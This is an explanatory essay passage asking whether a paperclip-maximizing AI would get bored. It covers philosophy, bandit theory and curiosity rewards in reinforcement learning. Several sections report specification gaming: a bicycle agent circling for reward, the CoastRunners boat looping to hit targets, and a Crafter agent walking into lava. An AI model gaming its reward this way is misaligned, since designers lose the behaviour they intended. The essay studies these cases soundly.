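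This supports the paperclip story less than it might seem to, because Fischer is defending a life that alternates among many pleasures, not one spent on a single thing without a break. Lamont wasn't drinking water continuously, and Fischer says that repeatable pleasures generally have to be spread out over time. Thomas Nagel, whom Fischer (2022) quotes in *Death, Immortality, and Meaning in Life*, also doubts that immortality would have to be bad, but he imagines an endless series of quests and discoveries.

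However, people may need breaks for reasons that don't apply to other minds. People enjoy water again when they get thirsty, which takes a few hours, but Taylor's Sisyphus wants another stone almost immediately. Fischer's argument doesn't establish how long the gap must be for a mind built differently from ours.

Williams's argument may also not apply to a paperclip maximizer because it concerns how much can happen to one person before she has had every experience that interests her. People also want things other than experiences of their own. Fischer distinguishes these two kinds of desire and gives the example of wanting to cure diseases, a desire that could last forever because new diseases keep appearing. A paperclip maximizer's final goal is entirely about the world outside it. Even after having every experience open to it 10,000 times, it could still have iron left to turn into paperclips.

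A. G. Gorman reinterprets Williams's argument to defend it against common criticisms, but thinks even the best version supports only a weaker conclusion. People with certain special psychological features might enjoy living forever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. This may be enough to persuade someone not to take the elixir. It is much less reassuring about AI, because a machine with a single final goal would have very special psychological features.

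Philosophers are still divided about the human case. Fischer says that most who have written about it are pessimists like Williams. In *Should You Choose to Live Forever*, he debates the question with Stephen Cave, who argues that boredom is one of several problems that people who want to live forever can't escape. But even if the pessimists are right, boredom takes a long time to set in. Fischer cites an estimate that someone immune to aging and disease would live for about 6,000 years before dying in an accident or a murder. A paperclip maximizer that took as long as Elina to lose interest would have three centuries to work.

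### Do these stories assume the answer?

Someone who makes the boredom objection can reply that Taylor and Rawls are cheating. Taylor announces that the gods have given Sisyphus an insatiable desire. Rawls asks his readers to allow that the grass-counter's nature is to enjoy counting grass and nothing else. Of course a character never gets bored if the author says so. An author could also write about a man who never needs sleep, but that wouldn't show that anyone can do without it.

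This is a good reply, but it can't show that every intelligent mind must get bored. The objector would have to explain what would go wrong in a clever mind that didn't, such as which part of the grass-counter's mathematical ability would fail if he never tired of lawns. Exploring doesn't require boredom, which undercuts the most plausible answer, that he would stop exploring and so stop learning.

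The reply works better if the objector claims only that such minds are unlikely. An invented example can't refute that claim, and Rawls himself expects grass-counters to be rare at best. Taylor offers real examples of creatures that repeat themselves, including birds that migrate across the world and back every year. He says it would be no kindness to put them in a cage with plenty of food, because they want to fly. These birds show that evolution can produce an animal that sticks to one cycle, but they aren't superintelligent, and the objector never denied that such animals exist.

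Still, grass-counters may not be as rare among machines as they are among humans. The least likely part of Taylor's story is that gods change what someone wants, but people who train AIs change what those AIs want all the time, sometimes by accident. A desire that almost nobody is born with might therefore be fairly easy to produce in a machine. We can't learn from stories about Sisyphus whether that desire would last, because that depends on how training works.

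### Can a repetitive goal require varied work?

A repetitive goal doesn't have to involve repetitive activity. People who expect a paperclip maximizer to get bored often seem to picture it bending wire. But to fill a galaxy with paperclips, an AI would have to find metal, design furnaces, build spacecraft and work out what to do with planets made mostly of gas. It might have to make discoveries in physics that humans never would, though its reason for doing all this would stay the same.

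A fascinating goal can also require repetitive work. An astronomer who wants to understand how galaxies form may spend years measuring thousands of faint smudges that look almost identical.

It is easy to mix up the goal and the activity, as the argument about pi in the comments below Muehlhauser and Goertzel's dialogue shows. The commenter who took Goertzel to be talking about boredom agreed that a line of code can calculate pi, but listed many things people happily do with pi. They look for patterns in the digits, prove theorems, invent faster algorithms, compete to write the shortest program, build special supercomputers, turn the digits into pictures, write books and celebrate Pi Day. The commenter concluded that pi was a terrible example of something boring.

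An AI that wanted only to calculate more digits of pi would have no reason to do much of what is on this list, such as celebrating Pi Day. If anything, the list supports the objection, because it suggests that even people obsessed with pi like to vary what they do with it. But some of the items would be useful to the AI. Faster algorithms and better computers both produce more digits, and the commenter noted that building a supercomputer draws on many scientific fields. So although Goertzel may be right that calculating pi doesn't take much intelligence, calculating as many digits as possible could use an unlimited amount.

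Another commenter thought the argument was a distraction, since it doesn't matter whether humans would find the AI's work interesting. That is true unless the AI has something like human boredom, in which case varied work would help to keep it going.

### What counts as doing the same thing again?

Whether an activity is repetitive also depends on how one describes it. Taylor makes ordinary human life look like that of Sisyphus by describing it from a distance. People on a busy street hurry to offices and shops to do what they did yesterday, so they can do it again tomorrow. Eventually their children take over. Someone who followed one of them for a week might instead see a difficult customer, a broken printer and the start of a love affair.

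Yudkowsky argues that people's boredom applies at some levels of description and not at others. Breathing is too low-level to be boring. At the other extreme, a scientist who has changed her beliefs in response to evidence thousands of times doesn't get tired of relying on evidence. He thinks people should look for novelty between these extremes. Tiny differences don't count as novelty there, so playing one level of Super Mario Brothers forever would be dull even if the pixels were a slightly different color each time. This is his account of how boredom should work in the long run, and he expects the brain's actual mechanism to be cruder.

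He illustrates the problem with a conscious version of the chess computer Deep Blue. At first it has no access to its own code. It plays new opponents, reaches new positions and invents new strategies, so it never feels that it is doing the same thing twice. Then it gains the ability to watch its code run. In every game, it sees the same code evaluate positions, sort the possible moves, pick the most promising, look one step further ahead and begin again.

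The games are as varied as before, but the computer can now see its whole life as one routine. Yudkowsky slightly fears that understanding intelligence completely would do the same to him, though he calls this a "cute little nightmare" and not his main prediction. He suggests that a mind able to edit itself could reasonably stop some levels from counting towards boredom, as people don't count breathing.

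If a paperclip maximizer had some kind of boredom, the effect would depend on which differences the AI ignored. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who stay entertained as long as the pixels change color, although humans would find their civilization extremely dull. A similar AI could treat every paperclip as new because each one was in a new place. Boredom would end the AI's interest in paperclips only if it treated everything it had done to make them, from mining to astrophysics, as a single activity.

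People don't usually see their own deepest goals this way. A father may be sick of packing lunches and driving to football practice, but he is unlikely to stop acting for his children's sake just because he has done it for 15 years.

The objector could answer that a natural way to choose the level is to ask whether the agent is still learning anything. Yudkowsky connects novelty with having something left to learn, and the Princeton students in the experiments by Geana and colleagues soon left games from which they could learn nothing. By this standard, inventing a better paperclip machine is not repetitive, but making the ten-billionth identical paperclip is, wherever the AI puts it. This is probably the objector's best choice. But an AI with nothing left to learn would get bored only if it wanted to learn for its own sake, and not just to make more paperclips.

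## Would an ideal maximizer ever stop repeating itself?

A paperclip maximizer has to leave the best method it knows and try something else to find better ways of making paperclips. If it had to keep doing this forever, even a perfect maximizer would have something like boredom. Mathematicians have worked out that, in simple cases, an agent needs surprisingly little switching.

### How often is a worse machine worth trying?

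The standard version of this puzzle is the bandit problem, named after "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces several slot machines that pay out at different rates. She doesn't know the rates, can play only one machine per turn, and learns about a machine only by playing it. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the problem to a 1933 paper about clinical trials, in which a doctor must choose a treatment for the next patient while still finding out which treatment works.

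Suppose a paperclip maximizer has two machines. Machine A makes a good paperclip on 90% of its runs and machine B on 80%, but the AI doesn't know this. It has to try both, and each run on B makes an average of 0.1 fewer good paperclips than a run on A. It can't safely try each machine ten times and keep the better one, because A might do worse than B in those runs by chance.

In 1985, Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved that any strategy that solves the problem must pick each worse machine a number of times that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the total number of turns, according to *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015). This minimum grows very slowly. Multiplying the number of turns by ten adds the same fixed amount to it, whether from 100 turns to 1,000 or from 100 million to a billion. Lai and Robbins also found a strategy that matches this limit, according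 to *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017), so in the long run an agent need not explore more than that.

For machines that either succeed or fail, the minimum number of tries of the worse machine is roughly

ln T / kl(p, q), where kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Here T is the total number of runs, ln is the natural logarithm, p is the worse machine's success rate and q is the better machine's. kl measures how quickly the AI could tell from a machine's results that its success rate is p, not q. When the rates are close, kl is small and telling the machines apart takes many tries. For rates of 80% and 90%, kl is about 0.0444, so the AI must try machine B about 22.5 × ln T times.

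| Total runs | Tries of machine B | Share of all runs | Paperclips lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 156 | 15.6% | 16 |
| 1 million | 311 | 0.03% | 31 |
| 1 billion | 467 | 0.00005% | 47 |

Between its millionth run and its billionth, the AI tries machine B only about 156 more times. Someone watching a million runs in the middle of that period would probably see only machine A.

These figures are only illustrative because the limit is asymptotic. It describes what happens as the number of runs grows without end, and it can be badly wrong for short periods. If machine B succeeded 89% of the time instead of 80%, the formula would give about 12,800 tries in the first 1,000 runs, which is impossible.

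The AI can never quite give up on machine B because B's poor results might be bad luck. After only a few tries, the results from an 80% machine look much like those from a 91% machine that has had a poor start. A strategy that would do well if B were the better machine has to keep checking B, even when B is the worse one. The limit therefore applies only to strategies that must do well whatever the true rates are.

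One strategy that comes close to the limit is a kind of optimism. The AI gives each machine the highest success rate that its record makes plausible and then picks the machine with the highest score. In one version described by Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, the score is

average success so far + √(ln t / n)

where t is the number of turns so far and n is the number of times the AI has tried that machine. Suppose B has succeeded in 80 of its 100 tries. After 1,000 turns its score is 1.06. If the AI then ignored it until turn one million, its score would rise to 1.17, although nothing about B had changed. By then the AI would have used A so often that A's score would be close to its true rate of 0.9, so the AI would go back and test B long before that.

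This is a kind of functional boredom, since using one machine for a long time leads the AI to try another. But the intervals between these switches get longer each time.

### When is a test no longer worth its cost?

An agent with beliefs about what its machines are likely to do can estimate the value of each test. That value depends on whether the result might change which machine the agent uses. If nothing the agent could learn about machine B would make it stop using A, testing B is worth nothing to it, however much it would learn.

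*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example in which such an agent explores at first and then stops for good. In paperclip terms, the AI has a steady machine that makes 5 paperclips a day and a mystery machine that makes nothing until some unknown day and 10 a day from then on. The AI thinks there is a 50% chance that the mystery machine will never start and a 25% chance that it works from the first day, with the other 25% spread over all the later days. It values each paperclip 90% as much as one made the day before.

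If the AI never tests the mystery machine, it gets an average of 5 paperclips a day. If it tests the machine on the first day and the test fails, the lost day brings its average down to 4.5. If the test succeeds, it gets 10 a day from then on. Testing therefore gives an expected average of 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4.5, or about 5.9 a day, so the AI should test the machine.

Suppose the AI tests the machine on day 100 and gets nothing. Given its starting beliefs, the chance that the machine will never start is now 102 in 103. Even if the AI assumes that the machine will otherwise work next time, another test is worth at most about 4.55 a day, less than the 5 it gets for certain from the steady machine. So the AI goes back to the steady machine and never tries the other one again.

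The AI might be making a mistake. There is still about a 1% chance that the mystery machine will start one day, and if it does, the AI will never find out. The strategies that Lai and Robbins studied have to do well whatever the truth is, so they can't run that risk. A maximizer only has to choose what looks best on average given its beliefs, so it can reasonably abandon an option forever.

How soon it stops testing depends on how long it can benefit from its discoveries. An AI that cared as much about paperclips in a million years as about paperclips today would test for far longer than the one in this example. But its iron supply would be limited, and a better machine is worth less when half the iron is gone, and almost nothing when only enough is left for a few more paperclips.

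### What if the world keeps changing?

So far, the two bandit machines have had fixed success rates. If machine A wears out or someone improves machine B, the old test results become outdated and the AI has to test again. This is the main case in which the AI has to keep exploring. Agrawal and colleagues used an example of it, a drifting slot machine, to explain boredom.

The worst case is a rigged casino, where the owner watches how the gambler plays and changes the payouts to hurt her. If she follows a fixed rule, the owner can work out her next move and make it a bad choice at least half the time. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi explain that she can protect herself by choosing partly at random, so that her next move is harder to predict. With two machines and a billion turns, one such strategy earns, on average, at most about 53,000 fewer paperclips than always using whichever machine turned out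 better overall. That is far more than the 47 lost when the rates never change, but only about 0.005% of a billion.

A paperclip maximizer in a changing world would therefore keep checking its alternatives for as long as the changes lasted, without any wish to be doing something else. It might have fewer changes to deal with over time, because once it had defeated any powerful rivals, it would no longer have to watch them and could make its factories as predictable as it liked.

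### Can exploring forever be dangerous?

An agent can have a good reason to stop exploring even when there is still something to learn, because exploring can destroy or incapacitate it. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any world whose probabilities a computer could calculate, it is certain to end up doing as well as any agent could from its position. Cohen and colleagues prove that such an agent will, with probability 1, end up destroyed or incapacitated unless its world offers nearly perfect rewards forever.

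The proof starts with an agent that has tried something 50 times, such as pressing a certain button, and it has never helped. There is a possible world exactly like the agent's own, except that the 51st press brings perfect rewards forever. An agent that must eventually do well in every possible world can't ignore that one, so it has to press again. The same is true after 51 presses, or 5,000. So the agent keeps trying everything it can for as long as it has the chance.

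The second step is that some of these actions are dangerous. If an action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. The agent will eventually be destroyed unless it first loses the ability to do anything that could destroy it, as when a hospital takes away a patient's pens to prevent self-harm. Cohen and colleagues call this loss incapacitation because an agent that can't harm itself can't do much else either.

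One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he could be missing out on flying for his whole life, but he thought it was unlikely and never jumped, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have had to.

By contrast, AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable theory of its world and picks the action with the highest expected reward, may decide that exploring further isn't worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable. They also propose an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor, perhaps a human, choose its actions whenever it explores. Mentee hands over control less often as it runs out of things to learn, and eventually does at least as well as its mentor.

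The theorem is about agents that must try everything. A bored person usually tries safe things before dangerous ones, so the theorem doesn't show that boredom is deadly. But it is a problem for the view that a more intelligent agent would always explore more. A paperclip maximizer can't make paperclips after it is destroyed, so it has a reason to settle for a method that works.

### Is boredom just good exploration?

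Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion in *In Praise of Boredom*, without the theorems. He describes a paperclip maximizer that first searches for better methods. As the search turns up fewer and smaller improvements, the AI shifts effort from thinking to manufacturing, always using the best method it has found. It may not even try things out, because it could often work out the answer by thinking. In *Value is Fragile*, another essay from 2009, he says most possible maximizers would do "just so much efficient exploration" and then spend most of their time repeating the best thing they had found.

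He thinks people are different because they want novelty for its own sake. Human ancestors evolved to enjoy new things because this led them to useful discoveries, but people also enjoy new things that are useless. He compares this to sex, which people still enjoy when they use contraception. In his terms, seeking novelty evolved as a means but has become a final goal for humans.

To show how much depends on this goal, he imagines a mind with nearly all human values except boredom. It might find the best experience available and replay it until the end of time. He also imagines aliens who don't mind repetition, each playing over and over the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever found, perhaps while unconscious machines look for a better game.

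Tim Tyler, a regular critic in the comments on Yudkowsky's essays, replied that almost any system that pursues goals will acquire boredom without anyone building it in. Getting stuck is a common way to fail. An agent that has to do science, invent technology and build spaceships won't succeed if it keeps searching the same small area, so it will learn to move on. On this view, boredom signals that an agent has used up nearby opportunities and should look elsewhere, which is useful for nearly any goal, much as energy is. Tyler added that Yudkowsky's maximizer seems immune to boredom only because, in the example, it has already found everything worth finding.

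But Tyler also said that a gold-mining agent would get bored of unprofitable scientific research, though never of digging holes. This is almost exactly what Yudkowsky expects of a paperclip maximizer. Both describe an AI that explores while exploring is useful, drops research that leads nowhere, and never tires of its main task. So although Tyler defends the idea that AIs get bored, his view doesn't support the hope that boredom will make an AI give up on paperclips.

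Tyler and Yudkowsky disagree about how to describe this behavior and how valuable it is. Tyler thinks human boredom is roughly what an efficient searcher would have, allowing for human limitations, so he sees no reason why a future built on efficient boredom would be worthless. Yudkowsky thinks such a future would be worthless, because the efficient amount of novelty eventually falls to almost nothing.

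The difference would show if someone gave each agent a complete list of the best methods. Tyler's miner would use the list and never explore again, whereas a person who loves crosswords doesn't want a book of the answers. Yudkowsky is probably right that at least some human boredom is more than a way to find better methods, since the Princeton students gave up easy money to get away from a dull game. Tyler can fairly reply that human boredom is also useful, and nobody has shown how much of it is explained by that usefulness.

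### Would there always be more to discover?

The argument that a maximizer will settle into repetition depends on it running out of useful things to learn. In a later online discussion, another critic of *Value is Fragile* doubted that a maximizer ever would. Mathematics contains problems that no single method can solve in every case. The critic argued that if any of these problems matter for filling the universe with paperclips, a maximizer has an endless supply of interesting work.

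A second commenter replied that play tends to become simpler when players come close to perfection. Beginners have few sensible strategies. Decent players have many, and this is when a game is most interesting. The best players have few again, because most of the strategies that decent players enjoy turn out to be mistakes. For example, Elden Ring is a vast video game designed to challenge even experts for hours, but soon after its release people found a way to finish it in under seven minutes, mostly by running through a few doors and twitching on the spot to exploit flaws in the program.

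Neither point is decisive. Games have fixed rules, and the universe may hold more surprises than Elden Ring does. But even with an endless supply of problems, a paperclip maximizer would keep exploring only if the answers led to more paperclips than it could have made from the computers it used to find them. It could leave infinitely many beautiful theorems unproved if proving them wouldn't produce enough paperclips.

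### Would minds without boredom lose out?

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky rejects another defense of boredom, which holds that boredom evolved because it was useful, so any mind without it might fall behind its rivals and die out. He answers that the human demand for steady novelty is just one solution that evolution happened to find.

One commenter thought that this missed the point, because Yudkowsky was imagining an AI so far ahead that it has no competitors. The commenter instead compared animals that seem to suffer from boredom, such as parrots, dogs, cats and humans, with animals that seem not to, such as spiders, sea urchins and most fish. The second group tend to be small, with small brains, short lives and many offspring, and each kind lives in a narrow range of conditions, so natural selection can adapt them to their surroundings without much learning. Animals that live longer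 or in more varied places have to learn. The commenter argued that powerful minds in competition would keep changing the world around them, so they would always have to learn and would always need boredom.

The survey is weak evidence, since the commenter mostly relied on how little an animal moves to decide that it doesn't get bored. But the claim about competition is partly right, because rivals keep the world changing and an agent in a changing world has to keep exploring.

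However, this is an argument for exploring, and an agent can explore without wanting novelty for its own sake. Suppose two companies compete to make paperclips. One tests a new machine whenever the likely gain is greater than the cost. The other does the same but also runs extra tests because its engineers are restless. If the first company judges the gains correctly, it should win. For competition to favor boredom, something must stop agents from judging the gains correctly.

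### Does a limited mind need a taste for novelty?

Calculating the value of information is hard. An agent would have to work out everything it might discover and everything it would then do differently, and no real mind has time for this. *Driven by Compression Progress*, a 2008 paper by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, starts from this problem. It argues that when computing power is limited and rewards are rare, designers should build curiosity into an agent from the start instead of waiting for the agent to learn that curiosity is useful.

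Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), tested a similar idea by imitating evolution. They simulated animals whose success depended only on how much they ate, then searched for the rewards that would lead such an animal to eat the most. An extra reward for something else might help the animal find more food than the obvious choice of rewarding it only for eating. Such a reward is called intrinsic when it is for novelty, surprise or learning, whatever the task.

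In one experiment, a simulated bird lived for 10,000 steps in a grid with three dead-end corridors. There was always one worm at the end of one of the corridors, and the bird couldn't see it without going there. As soon as the bird ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two, so the bird had to keep exploring all its life.

A bird that got a reward only for eating ate about 1 worm on average. Its picture of the world assumed that food stayed where it had been before, so it got stuck. A bird that moved at random ate about 61. The best bird they found ate about 409, and most of its reward had nothing to do with food. It got a small reward for eating and a much larger one for doing things it hadn't done lately. The size of this novelty reward depended on

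1 − 1/c

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. If it had just done so on the previous step, this is 0. If it hadn't done so for 100 steps, it is 0.99. The reward fades with repetition and comes back with time, which is quite a good description of functional boredom.

A second experiment shows how such a reward can help much later. The animal had to open boxes to get food, but there was no food in the first half of its life. The best rewards Singh and colleagues found made opening a box slightly less bad than ordinary hunger. The animal spent the first half of its life playing with the boxes, so it knew where they were and how to use them when the food arrived. With some other rewards, animals opened boxes even more often but didn't take the time to eat what was inside.

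Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, then tested a cleverer bird. This one could see the worm, but it could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Getting to the worm never required looking more than 8 steps ahead. A bird that couldn't plan at all moved at random, so no reward could help it. A bird that could look 8 steps ahead could always work out the route, so it got no benefit from the novelty reward. For birds with limits in between, the reward helped a lot, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning.

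In a repeat of the hidden-worm version with longer lives, the bird with the novelty reward ate about 745 worms per 10,000 steps. A stronger planner, which kept track of the places it had checked since its last meal, ate about 1,150. It still had to search for every worm, but it could work out where to search, so it didn't need a dislike of repetition to keep it moving.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that this is true in general, and that agents with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from extra rewards like these. Their evidence comes from tiny worlds and a small set of rewards that they expected to help. Which rewards helped also depended on what the agent was bad at. In another world, the bird kept getting lost in a dark room where it couldn't tell two places apart. The best rewards there made it avoid places it couldn't predict well, which is closer to caution than to curiosity.

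These experiments suggest why evolution might have given animals a taste for novelty. Singh and colleagues describe older studies in which rats crossed electrified grids to explore new places and, under certain conditions, hungry rats preferred exploring to eating. A rat can't calculate how much food it might find next month by learning its surroundings today, but if it enjoys exploring, it will learn them anyway.

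A paperclip maximizer could calculate far more than a rat, so it should need such a shortcut less. But its computing power would still be limited, so in a complicated universe it might find some version of the shortcut useful, and it would then probably treat it as a tool. A commenter in another discussion of Yudkowsky's views suggested giving an AI boredom during its "childhood" and letting the boredom fade as the AI learned better ways to decide what to explore.

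But the bird with the novelty reward valued novelty for its own sake, just as it valued worms. Its designers cared only about worms, but they had rewarded it for both. If someone trained a paperclip-making AI in the same way, it might come to want novelty as well as paperclips. It would then have a reason to keep its taste for novelty even after novelty stopped helping it make paperclips.

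## Do learning agents get bored, with and without a reward for novelty?

Unlike the simulated bird, many learning agents get a reward only for the task. We can find out where boredom in a machine would come from by comparing them with agents that also get a reward for novelty.

### What do agents do when only the task pays?

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In an early version, the program earned reward for riding towards the goal but lost nothing for riding away from it, so it learned to ride in circles.

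Suppose the program earns 1 point for every meter it gets closer to the goal. If it rides 10 meters closer and then 10 meters back, it has 10 points and is where it started, so it can repeat the lap to earn 10 more. If it also lost a point for every meter it rode away, each lap would earn nothing and only reaching the goal would be worthwhile.

In 2016, the AI company OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI assumed an agent trying to score well would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them again and again. Its boat caught fire and crashed into other boats, but the agent scored about 20% more than human players did on average.

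Most people would get tired of either routine within an hour. Both programs tried many other actions during training, because such agents act partly at random while they learn. But nothing in their rewards made the thousandth lap worth less than the first, so they kept repeating a high-reward loop once they found it.

Someone who makes the boredom objection can fairly answer that neither program was intelligent. The cyclist and the boat are better evidence against Elpidorou's claim that autonomous learners need boredom, because both learned a difficult skill without it. However, an agent with some boredom might have left the lagoon and found the rest of the course.

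### Why did an agent keep walking into lava?

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained an agent to play Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of the video game Minecraft. In 69% of the 10,000 games they then recorded, the agent died by walking into lava, so it might at first seem to have grown tired of living.

The agent earned 1 point the first time it did each of 22 things, such as collecting wood, making a stone pickaxe or mining a diamond, and nothing for doing them again. It also gained 0.1 points for each unit of health it gained and lost 0.1 for each unit it lost. An agent that starved could therefore lose up to 0.9 points as its nine units of health gradually ran out, while lava killed it immediately with no penalty.

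An agent that has done almost everything on the list has little left to gain. It can still earn points by recovering health, but only after losing points by getting hurt, and it values rewards 1% less for each step of delay. Losing a unit of health now subtracts 0.1 points, while regaining it ten steps later is worth about 0.09. By this arithmetic, an agent with nothing left to achieve does better by dying than by staying alive.

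The agent also walked into lava in 64% of the games in which it hadn't found a diamond, when it could still have earned at least one more point. Many of these deaths probably happened because the agent discounts later rewards. A diamond 300 steps away is worth only about 0.05 points to it, which is less than the penalty for losing one unit of health now. It also couldn't count on finding a diamond, since it found one in only 35% of games.

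Boredom is a poor explanation because this agent has no memory of earlier steps, so it can't tell how long it has been doing something. It seems to judge its progress by what it is carrying. Naderi and colleagues swapped the agent's tools and materials between an early scene and a late scene from the same game. In 89% of the games, carrying the late-game items lowered the agent's estimate of future reward in both scenes.

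Just before the agent walked into lava, this estimate was below zero 72% of the time, and the agent was nearly always low on food, water or energy. Some of the other deaths may have been accidents. But when Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a 2-point penalty for dying, it stopped killing itself and became much better at the two hardest tasks, collecting a diamond and growing a plant to eat.

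Naderi and colleagues describe the agent as depressed and compare it to successful people who have achieved everything they wanted. If the agent's state resembles any human one, satiation seems closer than depression, since each achievement was worth nothing after the first time. A paperclip maximizer values the next paperclip as much as the last one, so it would end up like this agent only when it could make hardly any more.

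### How do designers reward novelty?

An agent rewarded only for completing its task may never earn a reward. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put an agent in a simulated maze of nine rooms and rewarded it only for reaching a goal in the farthest one. It didn't reach the goal in any of their trials. When they also rewarded it for being surprised, it usually learned to reach the goal every time.

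The reward for the task is called extrinsic, and designers simply add the intrinsic reward to it:

total reward = extrinsic reward + intrinsic reward

*A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes an agent that uses a model to predict what it will observe next and earns intrinsic reward when the model is wrong. The same learning process that looks for ordinary rewards can then look for surprises too, so the agent doesn't need a separate mechanism for curiosity or boredom. As the model improves, familiar things stop surprising the agent and earn it less reward, which gives it a reason to go elsewhere.

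Researchers have since developed several ways to calculate the intrinsic reward, which they often call a bonus. These are four of the main ones:

| Method | Bonus | When it shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to a place | With every visit |
| Prediction error | (what happened − what the agent predicted)² | As the agent gets better at predicting |
| Random network distillation | (output of a random network − output of its imitator)² | As the agent sees more scenes like this one |
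| Learning progress | prediction error before learning − prediction error after | As the agent runs out of things it can learn |

The simplest reward for novelty is based on visit counts. For example, an agent might get a bonus of 1 the first time it enters a room, 0.5 the fourth time and 0.1 the hundredth. But in a game with detailed graphics, the agent may never see exactly the same picture twice, so every picture would count as a first visit.

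*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to measure novelty without counting. One neural network, with random settings that never change, turns each picture into a list of arbitrary numbers, always the same for the same picture. A second network learns to predict these numbers for the pictures the agent has seen. It does well on similar pictures and badly on unfamiliar ones, so its error is a measure of novelty.

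Random network distillation worked well on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player may have to make hundreds of correct moves between rewards. An agent given only the game's own rewards scored an average of 2,497. With the novelty bonus it scored 8,152, compared with 4,753 for an average human. In Venture, the scores were 0 without the bonus and 1,859 with it.

### How soon does the wandering stop?

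Suppose an agent can use machine A, which makes 1 paperclip per turn, or machine B, which makes an average of 0.8. The agent already knows both figures, so it can't learn anything useful from machine B. Without a reward for novelty, it uses machine A every time.

Now suppose each machine also gives a bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has used it. The agent tries each machine once and then always picks the one with the higher total of reward and bonus. If each has been used four times, machine A is worth 1.5 and machine B is worth 1.3, so the agent uses machine A. Each use lowers machine A's bonus. After 12 uses in total, machine A is worth about 1.29, so the agent goes back to machine B for a turn.

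Someone watching might well say that the agent had become bored with machine A. But it takes longer to do so each time:

| Use of machine B | Uses of machine A before it |
|---|---|
| 5th | 12 |
| 10th | 57 |
| 15th | 222 |
| 20th | 1,156 |
| 25th | about 58,800 |

After 25 uses, machine B is worth 0.8 + 0.2, or exactly 1. Machine A is always worth slightly more than 1, so the agent uses only machine A from then on. Its reward for novelty has reduced its output by a total of 5 paperclips. By contrast, the learners who face the logarithmic bound don't know the true rates, so they have to keep checking the worse machine forever.

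The number of times the agent tries machine B depends on the size of the bonus and on how much worse machine B is. If the bonus were twice as large, the agent would use machine B 100 times. If machine B made 0.98 paperclips instead of 0.8, the agent would use it 2,500 times. If both machines made 1 paperclip, the agent would switch between them forever without making fewer paperclips.

A bonus can also be persistent. Many agents learn over a series of episodes, such as separate games, and a designer can reset the counts to zero at the start of each one. If each episode lasts 100 turns, the agent in this example uses machine B 11 times in every episode. Over a million turns, it would make about 22,000 fewer paperclips than an agent without a bonus. The simulated bird's novelty reward was persistent too, because the reward for an action grew back when the bird hadn't done it for a while.

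Even the agent with the resetting bonus uses machine A for 89% of its turns. Its functional boredom never goes away, but it still makes nearly 98% of the paperclips it could.

### What is the noisy TV problem?

Prediction error has a well-known weakness as a reward, because some things stay surprising forever. Suppose an agent finds a television and a button that switches to one of 100 channels at random. Even an agent that understands the television perfectly can't predict the next channel. One common measure of surprise is −ln p, where p is the probability the agent gave to what happened. Here p is always 1/100, so every press earns about 4.6, no matter how many times the agent has pressed the button before.

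Burda and colleagues tested this by putting such a television in their maze. The agents learned much more slowly, but some eventually reached the goal consistently. So an agent can get away from the television, unlike the one in the thought experiment. These agents also got a reward for reaching the goal, though, and without it they would have had less reason to leave.

This problem can also occur in a game without a television. When Burda and colleagues gave an agent a bonus for prediction error in Montezuma's Revenge, it ended up going back and forth between two rooms, even though the bonus was meant to stop it from repeating itself. Their version of the game sometimes repeated the player's last move at random, so an agent near a doorway couldn't predict whether its next step would take it through. It kept making prediction errors there and earning the bonus. It scored 400, far less than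 the agent with no bonus.

Schmidhuber soon found a solution, which was to reward the agent for becoming less surprised, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), Schmidhuber described an agent that looks for situations in which it expects to learn something, and showed that it could do better than earlier systems in an artificial environment with random events.

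Suppose an agent's surprise at the television is 4.6 before it watches and 4.6 afterwards. It has made no progress, so it gets no reward. It also gets no reward for visiting an empty corridor it can already predict, because its surprise is 0 before and after. But if exploring a new room reduces its surprise from 4.6 to 3, it gets a reward of 1.6. The agent therefore loses interest both in what it already knows and in what it can't learn.

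This is closer to how people behave, because the Princeton students were least bored by the games they could learn. But learning progress alone doesn't explain why the giveaway games bored them more than the random ones, since there was nothing to learn in either.

Calculating learning progress takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to keep checking how much each experience improved its predictions. This is one reason Burda and colleagues developed random network distillation. It mostly avoids the television problem because the imitator only has to copy the random network's output for the picture already on the screen, which involves no chance, instead of predicting the next picture.

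An agent whose bonus depends on visit counts can also get away from the television, provided that the pictures repeat. After 10,000 presses, it has seen each of the 100 channels about 100 times, so the bonus has fallen to about 0.1. If the television never showed the same picture twice, an agent that counted pictures would be as stuck as one that tried to predict them.

### Have researchers built boredom into machines?

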